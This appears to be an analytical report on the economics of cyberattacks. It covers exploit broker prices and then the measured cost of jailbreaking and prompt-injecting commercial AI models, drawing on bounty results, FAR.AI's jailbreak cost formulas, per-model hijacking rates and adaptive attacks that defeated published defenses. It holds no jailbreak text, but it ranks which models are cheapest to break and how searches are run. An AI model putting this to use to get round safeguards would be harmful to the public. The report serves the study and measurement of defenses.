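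Exclusivity affects an exploit's price because a seller with several customers can spread the development cost across them. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum offered an exploit against Fortinet's network software for about $30,000, or $60,000 for an exclusive sale.

Governments also differ in what they demand of an exploit. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that US agencies insist on extreme accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes them toward very expensive exploits. China uses shorter contracts and keeps using exploits after the flaws become public. The two governments might therefore pay quite different amounts to get into the same phone.

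Part of the price goes to middlemen. Brokers have described commissions of about 15 to 17 percent, and resellers of finished spyware can add much more. One reseller paid the Israeli firm NSO Group $5.5 million for its Pegasus phone spyware and charged a Ghanaian agency $8 million.

Cheaper ways to reach the same goal limit what a buyer will pay for an exploit. Leaked contracts show that the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 to break into an email inbox. A customer who only wants someone's email has little reason to spend millions on a phone exploit, and making the phone harder to hack does little to protect the inbox.

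### What the brokers offer

Zerodium published a price list in November 2015, and Crowdfense, based in Dubai, followed in 2018. The table gives their highest offers, as listed in *Confirmed Historical Prices*. Pesoli and colleagues report the same 2024 figures. The phone prices are for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take over the device. Most of the later phone offers require a "zero-click" attack, which works without the victim doing anything.

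| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 | Crowdfense's annual growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $3 million | $5–7 million | 6–14% |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million | $5 million | 6% |
| Chrome | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million | 10% |
| Safari | $80,000 | not listed | $500,000 | $3.5 million | 42% |
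| WhatsApp | not listed | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3–5 million | 10–22% |

US consumer prices rose about 23 percent between 2019 and 2024, so Crowdfense's 2019 price of $3 million for an iPhone exploit chain equals about $3.7 million in 2024 dollars. Rising from $3.7 million to $7 million over five years is an increase of about 14 percent a year after inflation. The categories changed somewhat between price lists, which may explain part of the increase for Safari.

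Other starting points give very different growth rates. The price offered for an iPhone exploit rose from Zerodium's $500,000 in 2015 to Crowdfense's $7 million in 2024, or about 32 percent a year after inflation. But Zerodium was already offering $1.5 million by September 2016, and from then the price grew only about 18 percent a year after inflation.

Dellago, Simpson and Woods studied such lists in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022). According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, they found that the maximum prices the brokers published rose by about 44 percent a year. At that rate, before inflation, Crowdfense's $3 million would have grown to more than $18 million by 2024. The fastest growth therefore seems to have come early, when brokers were still working out what to offer.

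Newer lists are scarce. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) compared public offers early in 2026 but still used Crowdfense's 2024 list. In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a full exploit chain against the messaging app Telegram.

Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that high broker prices show AI has not made finding flaws cheap. The top price Vlcek cites, $9 million for a zero-click phone exploit, was already on Crowdfense's 2024 list, so it can't reflect what Mythos and other 2026 models did to the cost of finding flaws. It is also the price of a finished attack, so finding flaws could become much cheaper without lowering that price much.

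### Offers and sales

The prices that exploit brokers advertise are maximums. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the exploit developer Mark Dowd discussed how much the words "up to" matter in a price list like Zerodium's. A broker can announce a very large sum, get press coverage for it and pay nothing unless somebody delivers exactly what it asked for.

In 2023, the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reported that this was an increase from $200,000. But CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* described $200,000 as the lowest price in the new range. If so, there was no hundredfold increase. After Operation Zero had offered three times Zerodium's price for exploits against the messaging app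 Signal, the grugq, a former exploit broker, wrote in *Russian 0day thirst traps* that interpreting public prices is mostly speculation.

A more basic problem with using such offers in Schechter's scheme is that brokers seldom disclose which ones led to a sale. An accepted offer gives an upper bound on the cost to break, while one that nobody accepts gives at best a lower bound, and only if sellers believed the broker would pay. The public therefore can't tell which bound a price gives.

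Actual sale prices are better evidence. The 2015 leak from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, shows that it paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit the seller had priced at $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit first listed at $100,000. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor (2022) that Hacking Team paid in installments that it could cancel. A seller might therefore collect only part of the agreed price if the flaw was patched early. *Confirmed Historical Prices* credits Dellago, Simpson and Woods with finding that exploits usually sell for 30 to 70 percent of the advertised maximum.

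Some actual sale prices are also hard to interpret. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight exploits and sold them to the broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. The compilation calls the gap between this price and the broker's $20 million offer the most important fact in the field. But nothing suggests that each exploit was a full phone chain, and a thief who hasn't paid for the research can afford to sell cheaply.

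To estimate what an attack costs, we would need to know which product version each exploit worked on, how long it kept working, how many customers bought it, and how much the seller had spent on it and on failed attempts. Sales become public mostly through leaks and prosecutions, so even a large collection of known sales would leave out the most discreet buyers.

A customer's cost per victim can also be far below the price of the exploit. NSO charged $500,000 for installing Pegasus, $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, and $800,000 for 100 more, according to a leaked 2016 price list. A government that bought all of this would pay about $17,700 per phone, and $8,000 for each of the last hundred. This is the exception Schechter made for a thief who can reuse an attack.

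### Harder phones or richer buyers

Rising exploit prices could mean that phones have become harder to break, or that buyers have more money. If phones are harder to break, exploits cost more to build and brokers should buy fewer of them, but if demand has grown, brokers should buy more.

Nobody publishes the number of exploits sold. Zerodium reportedly spent $400,000 to $600,000 a month around 2015 and $1 million to $3 million a month around 2019. The midpoint of that range grew fourfold, as did Zerodium's top price for an iPhone exploit. This could mean Zerodium was paying more for roughly the same number of exploits, though the range is wide and it bought much else besides iPhone exploits.

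Demand probably did grow. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that many states buy hacking capabilities on the open market. Lawfare notes that many US agencies want such capabilities but are too small to build their own. Crowdfense's total budget rose from $10 million in 2018 to $30 million in 2024, and Operation Zero said it had raised its offers because of high demand.

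The best support for the explanation that phones got harder to break is that exploit prices moved in opposite directions. In September 2019 Zerodium raised its offer for a zero-click iMessage exploit from $1 million to $1.5 million and halved its offer for a one-click version to $500,000, according to iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones*. Buyers with more money to spend would probably have raised both prices. Zerodium also offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones for the first time, and Paganini (2019) quotes the company as saying that Android's security was improving with every release.

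Supply also affected prices. Zerodium said it had begun turning away some iPhone exploits because so many were on offer, according to Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*. Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, agreed that there were more of them but said many were not good enough for intelligence work. High prices had attracted researchers, some of whom could deliver only the easier kind of attack.

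Attackers still had easy options, though. Tech Monitor reported that Google's Project Zero, a team that tracks zero-days, counted 58 in 2021, the most since it began work in 2014. Only two stood out as novel, and most of the others resembled flaws that were already public. The count covers far more than phones and partly reflects better detection, but it suggests that defenders had left some easy routes open.

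Prices can also understate what defenders have achieved. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits. Suppose a buyer once paid $2 million for an exploit that lasted two years and now pays $5 million for one that lasts six months. The price is two and a half times as high, but uninterrupted access costs ten times as much, up from $1 million to $10 million a year.

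Better phone security probably explains a good part of the increase in exploit prices, and richer buyers probably explain the rest. Even if better security explained the whole increase, we would need to know what Apple and Google spent on it to say whether attackers have an advantage in the strict sense.

### A criminal market from the inside

Ordinary criminals pay much less. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied a Russian forum that sells tools for infecting computers on a large scale. Gaining access required about six months of building a credible false identity. The forum's records from July 2010 to April 2017 contained 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages. The study excluded zero-days, so the prices mostly reflect the work of exploiting a known flaw and the number of computers that still had it.

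The median package cost $1,500, and the most expensive cost $8,000. Packages containing only exploits had a median price of $3,000. Criminals could also rent an exploit kit, a web service that tries several exploits on each visitor. The median kit cost $400 for two or three weeks and contained about seven exploits, or less than $60 per exploit. Kit prices fell by roughly a quarter each year, while exploits bundled with malware became more expensive. Each trend is based on about half a dozen products.

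Allodi also found that prices fell as exploits aged, at a rate that depended on the software. In the study's regression, a Java exploit lost about 60 percent of its price when its age doubled, while an exploit for Microsoft software lost only about 5 percent, probably because many people had still not patched their Microsoft software. The sample included only five Java exploits, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

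Allodi checked 78 of the exploits against Symantec's records of attacks and found 66 there. When other measured factors were equal, exploits in a package that was twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of appearing in the records. This is a correlation, but it suggests that raising attackers' costs by even a few thousand dollars can prevent some mass attacks.

Prices were lower still on other forums. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price of $100 for hacking tools on forums easier to join. *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, by Fuentes and Ding, found exploits for already patched flaws selling for as little as $40. Some of the cheapest offers may be worthless, because fraud is common in these markets, as Kaspersky researchers describe in *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*.

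### Cheap attacks on neglected products

A $7 million iPhone exploit and a $40 exploit for an unpatched program can be on sale at the same time. TrendAI found that brokers offer much less for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet, than for phone exploits. Attackers are still interested in this equipment, and Pesoli and colleagues report that 48 percent of the zero-days Google saw in use in 2025 were in enterprise technology. A company whose employees all have well-protected phones may still be cheap to break into through its firewall.

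Exploits for some neglected products have no market price, but that doesn't show the products are secure. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that the fixed cost of building an exploit has kept attackers focused on widely used software. Suppose a program runs in 200 small clinics and an attacker could make $100 from each. Nobody would spend $50,000 on an exploit that earns $20,000. If an AI agent could build it for $5,000, the clinics would become worth attacking, even though neither the software nor any broker's price list had changed.

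Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to bring many such systems within attackers' reach. High prices for phone exploits would then be a poor guide to the security of other systems. The same caution applies to AI products, since a leading developer's chatbot may be hard to jailbreak while a small company's customer-service agent has hardly any protection.

### Whether anyone resells jailbreaks

*Confirmed Historical Prices* lists offers from Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero for exploits in phones, browsers, messaging apps and other ordinary software, but none of them is for an AI jailbreak. Jailbreaks may still be sold privately or on criminal forums, and those sales would not appear on a broker's list.

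If there really were no resale market, one reason might be that jailbreaks are too easy to find, which would be bad news for defenders. Nobody would pay thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, for example, when FAR.AI's tools could find one for $58.

Jailbreaks might also stop working too soon to support a market, at least against models that developers run on their own servers. If a jailbreak is worth $1,000 a day to a buyer who expects it to last five days, the buyer will pay at most $5,000. If it lasted a year, it could be worth up to $365,000. If a market failed for this reason, that would be a good sign for defenders.

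Or jailbreaks might be hard to sell. Allodi points out that sellers have to reveal enough about an exploit to attract buyers, but not so much that they destroy its value. Sellers on the Russian forum did this by naming the vulnerability's public catalogue number, so buyers knew what the exploit should do. Jailbreaks have no equivalent catalogue, and anyone who buys the text of one can copy and resell it. A seller might do better to keep the text secret and charge for answers from the jailbroken model.

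Buyers may also be able to get the same help from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. They would then have little reason to buy a jailbreak for a closed model, however hard that model is to break.

Prompt injections against widely used agents seem more likely to attract brokers. They can give a buyer access to other people's email and files, which is much of what governments already pay for when they buy phone exploits.

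## What it costs to break commercial AI models

Jailbreaks have no public price list, so the best evidence of how much effort they take comes from bounties and tests in which people try to break a model and record the effort. The results are hard to compare because some are in hours and others in queries or dollars. The tests also differ in how many forbidden questions a jailbreak must answer to count as universal.

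### Anthropic's bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built from classifiers, which are separate AI models that read a user's request and the chatbot's answer and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype by getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the attack got answered.

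About 183 people seriously tried, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Some of the highest scores came from very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details, so the attackers probably learned less than the scores suggest. One reported attack looked universal at first, but it relied on a software error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

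Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each hour of work. That is poor pay for a skilled attacker, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy and would make any model harder to jailbreak.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system with classifiers for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

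The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

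*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The table counts a break as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight. Running cost is the computing power the classifiers use, with the oldest system set to 100.

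| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Serious breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 100 |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 150 |
| Cheap check first, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 28 |
| First check reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |

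The newest system's record alone is weak evidence of progress because the number of breaks is small. If the newest system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious breaks on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the oldest, which is harder to attribute to chance.

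The fall in running cost is more certain. The newest system protects better than the oldest one with about 3.5 percent of the computing power, and it refuses slightly fewer production requests (0.05 percent, down from 0.073). Anthropic also had to pay for the research, but the paper, which has 29 authors, doesn't give a budget.

The saving is relevant to the third version of the claim, that the gap widens as both sides spend more. In this case, the defender's running costs fell steeply and attackers still did no better.

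According to the footnotes, expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. A bounty with no winner shows only that its participants did not succeed for the money on offer, and other people may be more capable or more determined.

### Whose hours to count

The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks for the oldest system reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one universal jailbreak for the second system took 100 hours, and the only serious break of the newest took 30 hours. These figures exclude the time spent by everyone who found nothing.

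Counting all participants' hours gives much larger totals. The public demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, while the newest system's bounty produced none in 1,736. But if the newest system were as hard to break as the demo, participants would find nothing in 1,736 hours about 63 percent of the time (exp(−1,736/3,700)). The two contests also used different questions and rules, so the comparison is rough.

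AISI's figure of 7 hours for a universal jailbreak, which Davies reported, counts only the time spent by experts who succeeded. AISI's testers are specialists who have worked on this for two years, and developers sometimes help them, so the figure is less bad for defenders than it sounds next to 3,700 hours.

OpenAI, for example, gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need longer. The hours are still useful for comparing models if the testers' access and skill stay about the same.

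Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 74 percent correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, its score fell to 49 percent and 32 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the second attack got past the safeguards but left the model little better than chance on these questions. Later research cited by FAR.AI suggests that this loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't rely on it.

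### OpenAI's rewards

OpenAI has run biology bounties since July 2025 but has published much less about how they went. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set the same task for GPT-5, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts.

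In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 again, this time for only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000, extended the program to GPT-5.6 and made it permanent. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The higher reward does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 is harder to break. In Schechter's scheme, an unclaimed reward gives a lower bound on the cost to break a model, but OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether anyone claimed the earlier rewards. If someone did claim the $25,000 reward, that amount would be an upper bound for the model it covered. OpenAI may also have raised the reward to attract better researchers or to compete with other bounties for their time.

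Nondisclosure agreements keep dangerous details from criminals, but they also keep outsiders from learning what the bounty found. Some discoveries may never reach the developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find a jailbreak lack a safe and reliable way to report it.

### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

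FAR.AI's leaderboard is the best source for comparing developers because it tested each developer's models with the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them public, into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

The team then tested each candidate in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every candidate on every request would have been too expensive, so they used three rounds:

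1. Try the candidate on 8 forbidden requests in a domain, and drop it unless at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and drop it unless at least half succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. It counts as a universal jailbreak if at least 75 percent succeed.

This standard is easier to meet than Anthropic's because a jailbreak can fail on a quarter of the requests, but harder because the jailbreak has to work on many more requests.

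Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (6 percent of candidates) and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2 percent). The tester's choices yielded 385 for Grok (77 percent) and 231 for Gemini (46 percent). The percentages are the share of candidates that worked in at least one domain. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

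To turn this into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through random candidates until one proves reliable. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The attacker first makes 8 attempts with each candidate, and makes another 95 only if the candidate passes that screen. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one candidate in 20 passes the screen, and the attacker expects to go through 100 candidates. The attacker then averages 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, and the whole search costs about $128. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts with every candidate and spend $1,030.

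The number of candidates depends on how common the working ones are and how much they differ. Ten minor variations on one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten unrelated jailbreaks, because a random search is less likely to run into one of them early. The formula therefore gives near-duplicates less weight. With that correction, the estimated costs were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
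|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

FAR.AI's better-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the team's total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This average is relevant to a buyer who wants many jailbreaks, but most attackers need only one.

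The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the average cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its cheapest domain. By the screened measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and none worked in biology.

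These prices cover only the fees for using the models, not the labor of building FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner would pay more for a first jailbreak. An attacker with the tester's experience might pay much less, since most of the tester's candidates worked on Grok.

### What "above $14,200" means

FAR.AI puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200. The figure comes from a statistical rule about searches that find nothing, not from a price anyone paid or asked.

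If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates work. (If exactly 3 in 1,000 worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent.) An attacker picking at random should therefore expect to test at least 333 candidates. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the expected cost of finding one that works.

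The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If the team had tried 2,000 candidates and found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled, even though the models would be no more secure. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or these techniques may not work in any combination. FAR.AI gives the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5, but that doesn't mean Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Claude's.

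If we apply the same rule to the tester's 500 candidates, fewer than about 0.6 percent of candidates chosen that way would work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the 77 percent that worked on Grok 4.5. That is a more than hundredfold difference for the same attacker using the same methods.

The bound also doesn't cover other kinds of attack. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in a podcast interview that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks are expensive to run at this scale but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates the security of Claude and GPT more than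 that of Grok, which fixed attacks already broke easily.

UK AISI reports that an automated adaptive attack needed about $330 and 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak for a system guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The cost is far below $14,200, though it excludes the researchers' time. The attack also used more than three times as many queries as all the participants made in the bounty on Anthropic's newest system. A developer that watches for suspicious accounts would have many chances to interrupt an attack of that size, so the number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

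### Why biology looks safest

Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two that broke in every other domain. Developers have worked especially hard to keep models from helping with biological weapons, so better safeguards are the natural explanation. FAR.AI's grading may also have contributed.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human judgments of 600 responses. It missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreak responses in biology, but only 5 of 44 in cyber. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on about 67 percent of them, below the 75 percent needed to count. The misses may have been concentrated in borderline answers, which would make the effect smaller, but the absence of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence than it seems.

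This problem matters less when the same grader compares two versions of one model. The tester's candidates included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. The same grader assessed both, so xAI probably did improve its biology safeguards.

The improvement did not extend to the other four domains. In each of them, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. Apparently, a developer can block jailbreaks on one subject without making the model any harder to jailbreak on others.

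A new release can also undo old repairs, because the developer has trained a different model. OpenAI tests for this by trying previously discovered jailbreaks on each new model. Every release must be checked against all the old jailbreaks, and that collection keeps growing. Attackers have to retest too, because a jailbreak for the old model may not work on the new one.

### Hijacking agents

Bounties for weapons questions are a poor guide to prompt injection. PromptArmor, a security company, tested 22 models against prompt injection in *FrontierBreach*. It gave agents office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and added attacks intended to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. Its attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

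Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result, at 2.4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0 percent. Grok 4.5 came last at 91.4 percent. The margins of error are 2 to 7 percentage points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but Grok 4.5 is clearly behind them.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak that FAR.AI tried, but PromptArmor's attacks hijacked it in a third of cases. A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack call for different defenses. A classifier that recognizes instructions for making a nerve agent wouldn't flag an AI agent emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong person, because the same email would be harmless if the user had asked for it.

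PromptArmor's results also show how developers' successive models compare:

| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success rate | Later model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |

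OpenAI and xAI made large improvements. The changes at Alibaba and Z.ai are within the margins of error. Moonshot's later model was easier to hijack than its earlier one, by more than chance can readily explain. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but that would not explain why some models did so much better than others.

OpenAI found a similar improvement in its own tests, at a much lower level of risk. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. This means the attack success rate per attempt fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent.

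If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate and a 19 percent chance at the new one. But OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for this evaluation, so attacks unlike GPT-Red's may succeed more often. PromptArmor measured a success rate 36 times as high for the same model, though with different attacks and tasks. Neither test measured what an attacker would have to spend.

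### Which developers are pulling ahead

The developers with the strongest safeguards have improved them over the past year. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. By July 2026, FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates could not produce a universal jailbreak for either company's latest models. These were different tests, so the results are not directly comparable. Timm and colleagues, who have seen both generations closely, describe the current safeguards as imperfect but much more robust, after more than a year of work on layered defenses.

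Gleave's view has also shifted. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he was until recently fairly pessimistic about whether developers could build effective defenses against people trying to cause large-scale harm with AI.

Davies, who credits the progress to investment in safeguards, found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Scores from F5 (2026), which sells security products, are consistent with this. In July 2026, the latest flagship models averaged between 38 and 53 percent on F5's capability tests, but its security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. A month later, F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, the same order as FAR.AI's.

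Google's models are harder to rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly cheap to jailbreak, while the Gemini 4 models had the lowest hijacking rates PromptArmor reported. FAR.AI has not published a price for jailbreaking Gemini 4, and good resistance to hijacking doesn't guarantee good resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had good resistance to jailbreaks but not to hijacking.

Cyber misuse may be harder to prevent than biological weapons misuse, because security professionals need much of the same help as criminals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To reach that rate, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it expected the safeguards to slow or block some legitimate security work at first. These are burdens on the defender, though OpenAI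 put no dollar figure on them.

That missing figure makes it hard to say whether attackers still have an advantage in the strict sense. Suppose, for illustration, that the 29 people who wrote Anthropic's 2026 paper each spent one month on the new classifiers, at $25,000 a month, for a total of $725,000. Outside experts then broke one of the systems, and their search very likely cost much less. On those assumptions, the attackers had the advantage, at least against that system. But Anthropic's $725,000 would pay for protection against every attacker, and each of them would have to repeat the search or get the jailbreak from someone else before Anthropic blocked it.

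An attacker can also choose a different model. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon doesn't need to defeat Claude's classifiers if Grok 4.5 will give adequate answers after about $100 of searching. Anthropic's spending protects the public from misuse of Claude, but the minimum cost of getting dangerous help depends on the least protected model that can provide it. Careful users are in a better position against prompt injection, because the attacker has to hijack whichever agent the victim has chosen. A company that switches from Grok 4.5 to a model with a 5 or 10 percent hijacking rate benefits even if nobody else switches.

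## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defenses

Contests and price estimates for commercial models leave out what the developer spent on safeguards. In a laboratory, researchers can hold a defense fixed and attack it with a small budget, then a large one. They can also raise the defender's spending and measure how much more the attacker then needs, which is the comparison that versions 2 and 3 of the claim require. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, since most use small models or a single defense, with nobody monitoring for suspicious accounts.

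The number of attempts an attacker gets can decide the result. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many comparisons of jailbreak methods keep each method's original search settings, so one method may get far more attempts than another. An attack success rate of 5 percent would be worrying if the attacker had only one attempt per request, but reassuring if the attacker had a thousand.

### Defenses that fell to adaptive attacks

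Researchers who propose a defense often test it on a fixed collection of old attacks. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defense, are harder to resist. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses, each with the adaptive method they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 90 percent of test cases against most of the 12 defenses.

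| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | One failed in every case; the other failed in 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

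One defense that relied on training let through 2 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, while an adaptive attack in the same setting succeeded 96 percent of the time. The defenses had not become weaker, but the earlier test had measured only how well this one handled known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The group was credited with a scenario if any one participant succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a single person is to succeed.

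Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with AI agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defenses and got past all of them, with attack success rates consistently above 50 percent.

These results are strong evidence that researchers had been testing defenses too gently, and they support version 1 of the claim, that someone can break every system. They are much less informative about what an attack costs. Nasr and colleagues write that their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense", and they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. By their standard, a defense is broken even if the attack takes a day on a cluster of processors. That standard is sensible for anyone who wants a guarantee, but renting the cluster would not be worthwhile for an attacker who stands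 to gain $100.

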